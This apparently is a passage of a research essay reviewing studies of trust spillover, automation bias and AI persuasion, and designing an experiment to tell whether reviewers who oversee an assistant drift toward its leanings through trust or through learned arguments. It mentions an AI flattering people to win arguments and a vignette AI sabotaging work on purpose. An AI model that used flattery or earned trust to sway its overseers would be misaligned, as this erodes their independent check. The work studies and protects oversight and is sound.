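Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe a later experiment with eight gauges, in which at most one aid was faulty. The loss of trust still spread to the other aids, and more strongly after false alarms than after missed faults. For their own surveys, they asked 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 others to imagine a drive in a rental car. People who read that the plane's oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in unrelated equipment, such as the autopilot and the landing gear, than people who imagined an uneventful flight. A false low-fuel warning had a similar effect in the car. In both surveys, people who said they felt more negative when devices fail lost more trust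 in the devices that hadn't failed.

Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave 392 people in the United States and India a story about faulty oxygen masks. Trust fell in the plane's other devices, and also in the pilot, the flight attendants and the airline's chief executive. Their analysis suggested that emotion partly explained the drop. Some of it could also be a sensible inference, since the same airline maintains the masks and the landing gear, but a faulty mask is a less obvious reason to distrust the flight attendants.

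Trust doesn't always spread this way. In early studies by Lee and Moray, which used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, a master's thesis by Atchley (2023), people supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. When one became less reliable, people lost trust only in that one. This would suggest that trust doesn't spread between tasks that are dissimilar enough, but Atchley acknowledges that coding faults in another of the tasks compromised the findings.

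Whether trust spreads may depend on whether people seem to be dealing with one agent or several. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, tested this with 82 students and a simulated app that controlled the lights in four rooms. Some students had one voice assistant for the whole house, while others had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in the first half, then became only 60% reliable in one room. Students with a single assistant changed their trust ratings for every room, while those with four lowered theirs only for the faulty room.

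Giving machines different appearances may not stop trust in one from spreading to another. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier study in which four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, and participants' trust still spread between them. An assistant that discusses medication, budgets and landlords under one name and in one tone is closest to the single-voice condition. Its users get few reminders that it may be much better at one subject than at another.

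Whether the students had one assistant or four, they cut back their use of automation only in the room where it had started to fail. Their behaviour was more selective than their ratings, so trust and reliance differed here too.

### Moral judgements of one AI and of all AIs

The experiments on automated aids deal mostly with reliability rather than good intentions. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examined moral judgements. In two experiments, with 720 and 684 Americans, participants read about an assistant at work, described as either an AI or a human. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, or followed normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral things.

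In the second experiment, the bad act raised the average rating for the AI assistant from 2.38 to 5.17. It also raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, about 40% as large an increase. When the assistant was human, the rating for humans in general rose only from 4.05 to 4.15. In the first experiment, which asked about narrower groups (chatbot assistants and human personal assistants), the effect spread to both. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are, though they didn't test this.

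Here the spread is from one AI to others, while the company's question is about spread from one topic to others. But if an overseer's opinion of one model affects her opinion of the next, moving her to a different model won't give the developer a fresh judge.

People can also keep their judgements of different parties apart. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people watch a technician carry out an ultrasound scan, in some cases with an AI that corrected any mistakes. They analysed the results together with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advisers. In both settings, errors lowered trust in the human expert but affected trust in the AI much less. This is weak evidence against spreading, because the AI had corrected the errors, so people had no reason to trust it less.

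### Do gains spread as losses do?

The company is worried about a gain in trust, but much of this research is about losses of trust. In the experiment with the lights, for instance, everything worked perfectly at the start, so trust had little room to rise.

There is a statistical reason to expect one failure to change a reviewer's trust more than one success. Suppose she thinks an assistant is right either 95% or 75% of the time. One right answer multiplies her odds in favour of the higher figure by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. One wrong answer divides them by 0.25/0.05, or 5, so it takes about seven right answers to make up for it. A single failure can therefore visibly reduce her trust, on the task itself and perhaps elsewhere, when a single success would barely change it. Over eight weeks, though, she may see hundreds of successes, which together could raise her trust substantially.

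The other experiments don't measure gains separately from losses. Nisbett and Wilson compared a warm lecturer with a cold one, and Marks and colleagues compared like-minded sources with unlike-minded ones. Neither included a neutral case, so dislike of the cold lecturer or the political opponent could account for the whole difference. Biswas and colleagues used an AI that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, but they fitted a single straight line to the results, which assumes that high and low beliefs carry over at the same rate. Manoli and colleagues compared harmful acts only with neutral ones, though they cite research on human groups in which good treatment by one member of another group often improved people's opinion of the whole group. Trust gained by an AI probably spreads too, but how far it spreads is mostly guesswork.

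A warm or flattering chatbot would be an especially useful test because people might like it more even though it is no more accurate. The results on political agreement give some reason to expect an effect, since a chatbot that tells users they are right resembles the like-minded source, which people credited with a skill it didn't have. But users may learn to discount praise from a chatbot that agrees with everyone. None of the experiments described here tested this, but researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to a warm or neutral version of the same assistant, having them discuss some topics with it, and then asking for their verdicts on other topics.

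### From trust ratings to verdicts on landlords

Trust can explain the company's broad shift only if contact with the assistant raises trust, that trust extends to topics nobody discussed, and the extra trust changes verdicts on those topics. The experiments above mostly concern the second step, and none tests all three together. Participants typically judge how competent or reliable a source is at a task with a right answer, such as identifying a faulty gauge, after fairly brief contact. The company's reviewers judge whether advice is acceptable, which is partly a question of values, and nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right.

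Carry-over at the rates in the AI experiment would be too small to explain all of the agreement on undiscussed topics in the invented case. Agreement with the assistant rose from 60% to 72% on the discussed topics. If trust caused all of that, then under the simple odds model r rose from 0.60 to 0.72. With a carry-over of 3.0 to 4.3 points for every 10, r on the undiscussed topics would rise to between 0.64 and 0.65, and agreement to about 64% or 65%, compared with the 68% the company observed.

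If trust spread at this rate, it would explain roughly half of the 8-point shift on undiscussed topics. Explaining all of it would require a carry-over of about 6.7 points for every 10. Eight weeks with one friendly assistant might produce that much, since they involve far more contact than ten rounds of a scripted task. But lasting differences between people probably inflate the experimental figures, and nobody has shown that beliefs about accuracy on grammar and travel carry over to questions of value at the same rate.

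## Evidence that people follow an AI without judging better

A reviewer's trust in an assistant changes her verdicts only if she acts on that trust. By the 1990s, psychologists were studying whether people do so by giving them a fallible automatic aid and counting how often they made errors by following it.

### Missing a fault and overriding the evidence

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than people who didn't. They missed events the computer failed to point out (*errors of omission*) and followed its recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them (*errors of commission*).

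An overseer can make both kinds of error. She might approve advice that gives a tenant the wrong legal deadline because the assistant didn't flag the mistake. Or she might reject sound advice because the assistant objected to it, even though the tenancy rules on her desk support it.

In the second case, she may never have opened the rules, or she may have read them and sided with the assistant anyway. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It attributes some automation bias to limited attention and some to how people make decisions, including a general tendency to save mental effort. Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

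The odds model describes a reviewer who reads the item, forms her own estimate and then lets the assistant's view outweigh it. A reviewer who doesn't read the item has no estimate of her own, and skipping a few items can shift her overall agreement a lot. Suppose she still matches the assistant on 60% of the items she reads, but stops reading one item in five and marks whatever she thinks the assistant would. If she knows its leaning, she matches it on every item she skips. Her overall agreement is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. The rise from 60% to 68% equals the whole shift that the company observed on undiscussed topics.

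If the overseer stopped reading because she trusted the assistant more, her drift is trust-driven. But she may just have been bored. The comparison group would not fully rule out boredom. Its members may be just as bored and skip as many items, but they can't drift toward the assistant's leaning because they don't know it.

Romeo and Conti summarise earlier reviews, which found that automation bias grows when it is hard to check whether the automation is right. High accuracy can make the problem worse, because people stop checking a system that rarely fails. In the newer studies, explanations often made users more accepting of a system without making their decisions more accurate. Putting more effort into verification reduced complacency. We can't infer how common automation bias is from these findings, because the review included only studies designed to examine automation bias or over-reliance.

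### Trust after one problem and reliance on the next

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured trust repeatedly while people worked with an AI. On each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final choice and learned who was right. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. This let the researchers compare each rating with what the same person did on the next problem.

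Twenty doctors diagnosed synthetic patients, choosing among four conditions. Two groups of 30 laypeople chose between two answers to school science questions. The "AI" was a program set to be right 71% of the time for the doctors and one lay group. For the other lay group, it was set to be right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

The analysis covered only problems where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected correct AI diagnoses 68% of the time when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

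Greater trust therefore went with accepting more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. This looks like greater readiness to accept its answers, with no sign of better discrimination, the ability to tell sound outputs from flawed ones. Greater readiness alone couldn't have helped the doctors much, because they were right 74% of the time on their own and would have done slightly worse by following the AI on every problem.

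The doctors' percentages are based on few decisions. At these rates of accuracy, we would expect 20 doctors to disagree with a wrong diagnosis only about 150 times in total, and the researchers then split those cases by level of trust.

In the three groups, the correlation between trust and the rate of switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. These figures overstate how well trust predicts individual decisions, because the researchers first grouped the decisions by trust rating and averaged them, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the switching rate rises in a straight line from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, with equally many decisions at each rating. The correlation between ratings and average switching rates would be 1, but the correlation between ratings and individual decisions would be only about 0.25.

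A bigger problem for finding the cause is that Srinivasan and Thomason didn't randomise trust. They also combined decisions from different people, so a doctor who was unsure of her own medical knowledge may have both trusted the AI more and switched more often. Even within one person, other things change along with trust. Someone who has just seen the AI correct her mistake could switch next time because she trusts the AI more or because she trusts her own judgment less.

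### Giving people a reason to doubt, or just more time

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested ways to reduce over-reliance, this time assigning participants to conditions. In one condition, whenever a participant's trust was above 8, the AI's answer came with a *counter-explanation*, which gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. At these moments of high trust, over-reliance was 10% to 23% lower than in a group without counter-explanations, and final decisions were 8% to 20% more accurate. Showing counter-explanations on every problem helped less. Among laypeople with the overconfident AI, those who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than those who never saw them.

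A counter-explanation gives people new information, so better decisions don't prove that they had neglected what they already knew. A pause gives them none. In a further experiment with laypeople on the science questions, participants with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final choice. This also reduced over-reliance, which suggests that some of their errors came from not looking closely enough. (When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking didn't make people use its advice any better.)

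Comparing moments of high trust between conditions can mislead, because counter-explanations can change which participants reach high trust. If they lower trust among the more gullible participants, the remaining moments of high trust come from more careful people, and over-reliance falls even though nobody has changed how they decide. Reassuringly, counter-explanations also helped in almost all cases when the researchers counted every disagreement with the AI, whatever the level of trust, although the improvement was smaller.

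### Arguments that add no new facts

The doctors usually saw only a diagnosis and a confidence figure. An overseer who can also read the AI's reasoning might find it easier to spot its mistakes. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants decided whether to hire each candidate, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. They didn't learn whether they had been right.

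For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, one for education and one for experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI didn't have. This rating counted for more than either of the other two in the formula that set the right answer. The researchers chose at random whether participants saw no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning from the AI.

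| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI when it lacked a key fact | Gain in accuracy in the second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

So people agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning, even though they knew that it was missing something important. The extensive version gave three arguments for the same recommendation instead of the brief version's one, but raised agreement by only another 0.4 points. Participants may have taken the presence of reasoning as a sign of quality without weighing it. But someone who does weigh the arguments might also learn little from the second and third if they rest on the same two ratings.

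Chen and colleagues describe the higher agreement as higher trust, but participants could have agreed more because they found the arguments convincing, without their opinion of the AI changing. In that case, they had reasons for their decisions but still made poorer use of what they knew. The AI's reasoning covered only education and experience, so it gave them no grounds to neglect personality fit. A reviewer may likewise be able to repeat the assistant's argument for a verdict while overlooking something she knows that wasn't available to the assistant.

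The loss of accuracy is less certain than the rise in agreement. The last column shows the improvement from the first phase to the second. Reasoning made participants modestly more accurate in the first phase, so part of the smaller gain may come from a higher starting point.

An AI can also change people's views just by selecting from information they already have. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on one of four health topics, such as raw milk. The results covered both benefits and harms. Some participants also saw an AI summary, drawn entirely from those results, that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. Their attitudes were about 0.4 points closer to the summary's side, on a six-point scale, than those of people who saw no summary.

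The summaries had more effect on people who said they trusted AI in general, at least on some measures. For summaries of benefits, each extra point of trust on a six-point scale was associated with 0.25 points more influence on attitudes. For summaries of harms, trust made no clear difference to the influence on attitudes, but it did to the influence on people's intentions and policy support. Four of the six tests of trust's role were statistically significant.

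Xu and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory and asked about trust only after participants had seen the page, so the summary may have affected the answers. The result doesn't establish that people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade, and it doesn't concern trust that people gain by using a particular system.

### Four wrong answers in a row

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled an assistant's record of right and wrong answers to test whether people stop following an AI that keeps making mistakes. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then got advice from a language model on five of the questions, either in a conversation or as an answer with no argument, and could change their answers.

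On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants received feedback, learning the right answer after each question. On the fifth question, every assistant argued for a wrong answer. The researchers chose a question that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how many participants then switched to the wrong answer.

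| Form of advice | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, a good record led two-thirds of participants to give up a correct answer that they had been almost sure of. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.)

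In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence on the fifth question. Without feedback, about 90% adopted the assistant's answer, whether the assistant had answered all, half or none of the four earlier questions correctly. With feedback, 95% followed the assistant that had always been right, and 61% still followed the one that had always been wrong.

Following the assistant did not make these participants better judges. In the first experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer on the fifth question about half the time, so participants could have improved by accepting only its good arguments. Their average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%.

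People were better at resisting false arguments when they already felt sure of the answer. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when people started out 90% confident, an assistant was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed when arguing for the truth than when arguing for a false answer, compared with about one point when they started out 50% confident. If this applies to overseers, they will be easiest to mislead on the items they are least sure about, which is where the developer most needs an independent check.

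Noticing an assistant's errors did not always stop people from following it. In the second experiment, participants without feedback said the unhelpful assistant had been wrong more often than the helpful one, yet they had followed both equally. In the first experiment, participants given feedback rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most had just taken its advice.

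Being pleasant may also help an AI to persuade. When a model flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of it winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant opened the conversation. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference.

The company's reviewers are mostly like the participants without feedback, since nobody tells them whether advice about landlords was acceptable. But they can see whether the assistant's spreadsheets add up. If the assistant's record raised their trust, it probably did so through work they could check, and that trust then had to carry over to its advice about landlords. If they could check none of its work, the company should look harder at other possible sources of trust, such as the assistant's manner or its habit of agreeing with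 them.

### Does contact build trust?

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on an AI from the start, although they had expected people to begin wary and come to trust it with use. In their fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with a language model on the first question adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. After the model had answered four questions correctly, they adopted its answer 90% of the time, but the increase was not statistically significant. Reliance fell when participants saw the model make mistakes.

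This is roughly what we would expect from sensible people who begin with a good opinion of the AI. Suppose a person thinks it is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. Four more right answers raise her estimate to 12/14, or 86%. Four wrong ones lower it to 8/14, or 57%. If she had started at 50% and held that belief just as firmly, four right answers would have raised her estimate by a larger amount, to 9/14, or 64%.

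Contact with a reliable assistant should therefore raise trust most among reviewers who began as sceptics. The company could check whether its shift is concentrated among them. It would need to make the same check in the comparison group, because people who give an unusually low first rating tend to give a higher second one anyway.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models is lost rather than gained, which is a little stronger than their results support. The fourth experiment's main comparison was uneven because the helpful model always argued for the truth on the first question but only half the time on the last. When the researchers corrected for this in an exploratory analysis, reliance rose from 74% to 90%. The rise was statistically significant, though borderline in another version of the analysis. In the first experiment, reliance on the helpful assistant also rose,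 from 80% to 95% over the first four questions. A good record probably increases reliance somewhat when people can see that it is good.

Five conversations of at most five minutes each are also weak evidence about eight weeks of work. In that time, reviewers may grow fond of an assistant or discover faults that a short experiment would miss.

### Three claims about trust

The company can attribute its broad shift to trust only if it believes that people who trust an AI more also follow it more, that trust causes them to follow it, and that contact with the AI raises trust. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

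The first claim has good support for questions with a right answer. In the study of doctors and laypeople, higher trust was associated with more switching to the AI's answer in all three groups. The support is weaker for questions of value, which are closer to what the company's reviewers judge. General trust in AI predicted only some of the effects of the search summaries, and participants' trust ratings made no difference in an experiment on moral persuasion.

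There is moderate support for the claim that trust causes reliance. Researchers can't assign trust directly, so they change something that should affect it. Vodrahalli and colleagues changed the label on advice, and participants used the advice more often when they expected the labeled source to be good at the task. Jones and colleagues changed the assistant's record. Among participants who saw only bare answers and received feedback, a helpful record raised the share who followed a wrong answer from 6% to 25%. A bad record might reduce reliance by making people read the assistant's arguments more critically, but that can't explain this difference, because these participants had no arguments to read.

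Jones and colleagues suggest that people may simply learn how well the assistant's answers predict the truth, without forming a personal bond with it. For the company's purposes, this learning still counts as trust.

The claim that contact raises trust is the weakest of the three. The effect seems to depend on how much people trust the AI to begin with, how well it performs and whether they can see that performance. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that trust rose just because reviewers spent eight weeks with the assistant. Suppose, as before, that a broad shift is 80% likely if trust rose and 70% likely if reviewers learned a principle. If she starts with a one-in-three chance that trust rose, instead of even odds, observing the shift raises that chance only to about 36%.

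## Recording the shift so that its cause can be tested

The company couldn't tell whether trust or learning had changed its reviewers' verdicts, because it knew only the verdicts, the topics the reviewers had discussed and the assistant's leanings. Suppose it runs the study again with 60 new reviewers and 120 new items, and this time plans what to record.

### What to record, and when

Before assigning anyone to a group, the company collects a full round of verdicts. For each item, it asks for a yes or no and a probability that the item is acceptable.

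It also asks how much each reviewer trusts AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) used a single question, asked before exposure, about how far participants trusted chatbots to give them reliable information. Such a question is crude, but it helps make the groups with and without the assistant comparable. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot and used participants' initial trust in AI to balance the conditions. With only 60 reviewers, the company could rank them by trust, pair neighbours in the ranking and toss a coin to decide which of each pair works with the assistant. The others form the comparison group.

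During the eight weeks, the company saves every conversation rather than just a list of topics, because an argument about when medication advice should send people to a doctor also bears on advice to tenants. Two readers who haven't seen any verdicts go through the conversations and mark, for each of the 120 items, whether any argument bears on it. They also note where the assistant gave its view without an argument, since reviewers then learn its leaning but get no reason to share it. The readers should finish before anyone looks at the second-round verdicts, because knowing which verdicts changed could influence what they count as relevant.

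Trust and mood need separate questions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people discussed a topic with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it, then rated their trust in the AI, its competence and its warmth on separate scales. They gave higher ratings on all three when the AI shared their opinion. If trust is rated only at the end, a higher rating could therefore be a result of changed verdicts. The company could collect ratings every two weeks, along with verdicts on a few spare items, to see which changed first.

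The trust questions should cover the assistant's reliability on each topic and its intentions, because a reviewer who stops suspecting it of bias may change her verdicts only on items she thinks it favours. The last set of trust questions should come a few days before the second round, so that it doesn't remind reviewers of the assistant just before they judge. Questions about mood should come after the verdicts, because asking them first could remove the effect the company wants to measure. In the experiment on sunny and rainy days, asking about the weather first removed its effect on people's answers.

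Then all 60 reviewers judge the 120 items again.

### Separating known leanings from known arguments

For each item, the company needs to know whether reviewers believe they know which side the assistant favours, and whether they have come across an argument relevant to the item. The item set should include all four combinations.

The table shows why, using two invented cases. It lists how many percentage points further reviewers shifted toward the assistant's side than the comparison group did. In the first case, only trust matters, and the shift is 16 points on items where reviewers have a belief about which way the assistant leans. In the second, only arguments matter, and the shift is 16 points on items where reviewers have seen an argument. In both cases, the shift is 1 point on all other items.

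| Items | Only trust matters | Only arguments matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed leaning, argument met | 16 | 16 |
| Believed leaning, no argument met | 16 | 1 |
| No believed leaning, argument met | 1 | 16 |
| No believed leaning, no argument met | 1 | 1 |

If every item belongs to the top or bottom row, the two cases give identical results. An unplanned set will probably consist mostly of such items, because reviewers learn the assistant's leanings and its arguments in the same conversations.

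The company can get items with a believed leaning but no argument by having the assistant give verdicts without reasons on some topics. Items with an argument but no believed leaning are harder to find, since a reviewer who has heard the assistant's argument can often infer its conclusion. The assistant could set out considerations on both sides of some questions without reaching a conclusion, or the company could pick items on which two of the assistant's arguments conflict. If there are few such items, the comparison has to rely mainly on the second row.

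Each combination should contain the same mix of items the assistant favours and items it disfavours. Otherwise, a reviewer whose mood makes them accept more of everything could appear to shift more on one kind of item than another.

### Items on which reviewers are wrong about the AI

Items where reviewers are wrong about which way the assistant leans are especially useful. Suppose the assistant sounds cautious, so reviewers expect it to reject any advice about withholding rent, but it actually accepts such advice if the tenant is told to see a lawyer first. When advice includes that step, a reviewer who defers to the assistant will move toward "unacceptable", while one who has accepted its actual reasons will move toward "acceptable".

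People sometimes misjudge an AI's position even with its answer in front of them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans each rated 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read an AI's response to each claim, marked which side they thought it took and rated the claim again. They got the AI's side wrong in 712 trials (9.8%).

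These mistakes had a large effect on the results. Participants appeared to move against the AI in 19.3% of trials when the researchers scored moves by the AI's actual side, but in only 12.2% when they used the side participants thought it had taken. Participants moved against the AI's actual side in 75% of the trials where they had mistaken that side, compared with 13% of the others. The mistaken trials made up less than a tenth of the total but accounted for nearly two-fifths of the apparent moves against the AI.

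This is good evidence that the company should record which side overseers believe the AI favors, but it doesn't show that participants deferred to the AI. The responses contained reasons, and someone who mistook which side the AI favored had presumably misread its reasons too, so she may have been persuaded by the argument she thought she had read.

The rent example has the same weakness. A reviewer might think the assistant's principle is to avoid anything risky, agree with it, and reject the advice on that basis. She would have a reason for her verdict, although it isn't the assistant's. The company can make this less likely by looking for wrong beliefs among items where the saved conversations contain no relevant argument.

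### Asking people to predict the AI's verdict

To measure which way people believe the assistant leans, the company can ask them to predict what it would say. Hong and Roth (2026) did this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", actually the language model GPT-4, then predicted how the robot would answer a follow-up question. The instructions told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained each guess.

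Reviewers were right 61.4% of the time. When they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose only to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. So confidence and accuracy need separate records. A reviewer's confidence shows whether she believes the answer she leans toward, and the assistant's own answers show whether that belief is right.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of follow-up. When the follow-up changed an assumption behind the original question, volunteers without explanations were right 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Items that change a familiar condition may therefore help reveal wrong beliefs.

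If reviewers predict the assistant's leaning this badly, scoring them by its actual leaning would hide most of their drift. Suppose they move 18 points toward the side they believe it favours, and identify that side correctly on 61.4% of items. Their shift toward the side it actually favours would be 18 × (0.614 − 0.386), or only about 4 points. Eight weeks of contact should make the company's reviewers better predictors than these volunteers, but how much better would have to be measured.

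### When people attribute their own views to the AI

Asking the 30 exposed reviewers shortly before the second round, though the obvious choice, could produce biased answers, because people tend to assume that those they like agree with them. In *Heroes and villains*, Turnbull-Dugarte and Wagner (2025) had 1,617 British people read about a local councillor who had either donated money to a charity or stolen from it. When asked to guess the councillor's party, which the text never mentioned, participants assigned their own party to the donor 75% of the time and to the thief 22%.

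The effect may often be smaller. *Do People Contrast and Assimilate Candidate Ideology?* (2018) describes an experiment that varied how much people liked a fictitious candidate. People placed a liked candidate only modestly closer to their own views, and the experiment did not find that they placed a disliked candidate further away.

Religious belief is a closer parallel to trust in an adviser. In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009), changing people's own beliefs had a similar effect on what they thought God believed, but a less consistent effect on what they thought other people believed. None of these experiments involved an AI, and reviewers have less to guess about an assistant that states its views every day. They are probably most at risk of assuming it shares their views on topics they never discussed with it.

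A reviewer who attributes her own views to the assistant can appear to drift when she hasn't. Suppose she changes 12 verdicts for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. If her beliefs about its leaning are unrelated to her own views, about six changes will count as moves toward it and six as moves away. If she attributes her new view to the assistant 75% of the time, nine will count as moves toward it and three as moves away. Over 80 items, the net six moves would add 7.5 points of drift that never happened. (Wu and colleagues' scoring by perceived side has this problem too, since participants marked the AI's side on the same page as their second rating.)

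One remedy is for the company to have 20 other people spend the same eight weeks with the assistant, then predict its verdicts without giving any of their own. An item would have a believed leaning if at least 16 of these predictors chose the same side. Random guessing would produce that much agreement on about 1.2% of items, or one or two out of 120. Items on which the predictors split evenly would count as having no believed leaning. Individual reviewers may still hold firm beliefs about those items, but if their beliefs are split as well, the resulting shifts should roughly cancel out.

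Separate predictors break the link between a reviewer's own changes of mind and the leaning used to score them, but they don't fully solve the problem. If the assistant teaches everyone the same principle, the predictors may adopt it and attribute it to the assistant, even on items where the assistant doesn't apply it.

The other remedy is to ask the reviewers which way they think the assistant leans on each item before they have had time to grow fond of it. But these early predictions rest on the assistant's reputation, and eight weeks of contact may correct them, so they are most useful as a check. If they match the separate predictors' answers on an item, fondness for the assistant is unlikely to have produced them.

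### Calculating the signed shift

The *signed shift* is the share of verdicts that moved toward a leaning minus the share that moved away from it:

signed shift = (moves toward − moves away) ÷ all verdicts

For yes-or-no verdicts, the signed shift equals the rise in agreement, so the 12-point rise on discussed topics in the company's original study was a signed shift of 12 points toward the assistant's actual leaning. Counting moves in both directions also shows how unsettled the verdicts are, since a shift of 18 points could come from 22% moving toward the assistant's leaning and 4% moving away, or from 40% moving toward it and 22% moving away.

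Reviewers' probabilities can show changes too small to alter their verdicts. Wu and colleagues multiply the change in a rating by +1 if the AI supports the claim and by −1 if the AI opposes it. A reviewer who goes from 35% to 45% on a claim the AI supports scores +10, even though she still rejects the claim.

Suppose that in the new study the separate predictors find a believed leaning on 80 items and none on the other 40. The company scores the 80 items by the believed leaning and the other 40 by the assistant's actual leaning, because a principle learned from the assistant should usually move verdicts toward its actual side. It uses the same labels for both groups of reviewers.

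| Group and items | Verdicts | Moved toward | Moved away | Signed shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed, 80 with a believed leaning | 2,400 | 528 (22%) | 96 (4%) | 18 points |
| Comparison, same 80 | 2,400 | 192 (8%) | 144 (6%) | 2 points |
| Exposed, 40 without one | 1,200 | 108 (9%) | 72 (6%) | 3 points |
| Comparison, same 40 | 1,200 | 96 (8%) | 72 (6%) | 2 points |

On items where reviewers thought they knew the assistant's view, the exposed group moved 18 − 2 = 16 points further than the comparison group. On the other items, it moved 3 − 2 = 1 point further. The extra shift on the first set of items is therefore 16 − 1 = 15 points.

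This suggests that trust contributed to the shift, because overseers can defer to the AI only if they have a belief about what it favours. A principle that applied equally often to both kinds of item would have shifted verdicts on both by similar amounts. A generous mood would have done the same, as long as both kinds had the same mix of favoured and disfavoured items.

But the 15 points don't prove it. If reviewers had discussed the 80 items with the assistant but not the 40, good arguments about the 80 would produce the same figure. The company would have data for only the top and bottom rows of the earlier table.

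The analysis should therefore calculate the shift separately for items on which overseers believe the AI leans one way but have seen no relevant argument. If the exposed group also moved about 16 points further than the comparison group on those items, trust becomes a much better explanation. If the difference is about 1 point, the arguments probably caused the shift. An even stronger test would randomly vary how much overseers trust the AI or the reasons they are given.

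### Errors in before-and-after comparisons

People sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing has happened to them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge the same six moral dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. People switched sides in 14% of cases.

This instability can look like drift if the company selects verdicts by their starting point, because of *regression to the mean*. Suppose that 60% of first-round verdicts match the assistant's leaning, and that 7% of all verdicts then move toward it by chance and 7% move away, so the signed shift is zero. If the company looks only at the 40% that began on the other side, every change is a move toward the assistant, and the shift appears to be 7/40, or 17.5 points. Selecting the reviewers who disagreed with the assistant most would also inflate the shift.

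Making the same selection in the comparison group corrects for much of this. It is better to hold two rounds before exposure, using one to select items or reviewers and the other as the baseline for measuring change. The two rounds would also help identify unstable items. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong held a third round, people who had switched sides on a dilemma had about five times the odds of switching again.

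Remembered answers, by contrast, can hide real change and pull the signed shift toward zero, because a reviewer who recalls her first verdict may repeat it to seem consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. The company can do the same, but it should put the altered items to the assistant again in case its leaning has changed. It could also save some items for the second round, so that nobody could remember an answer to them. The company could compare the groups' verdicts on these items directly, because a coin toss formed the groups.

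Reviewers may also guess what the study is about and either resist the assistant or play along, so the error could be in either direction. Kim, Seckin and colleagues presented their follow-up survey as an unrelated study, which probably makes the purpose harder to guess.

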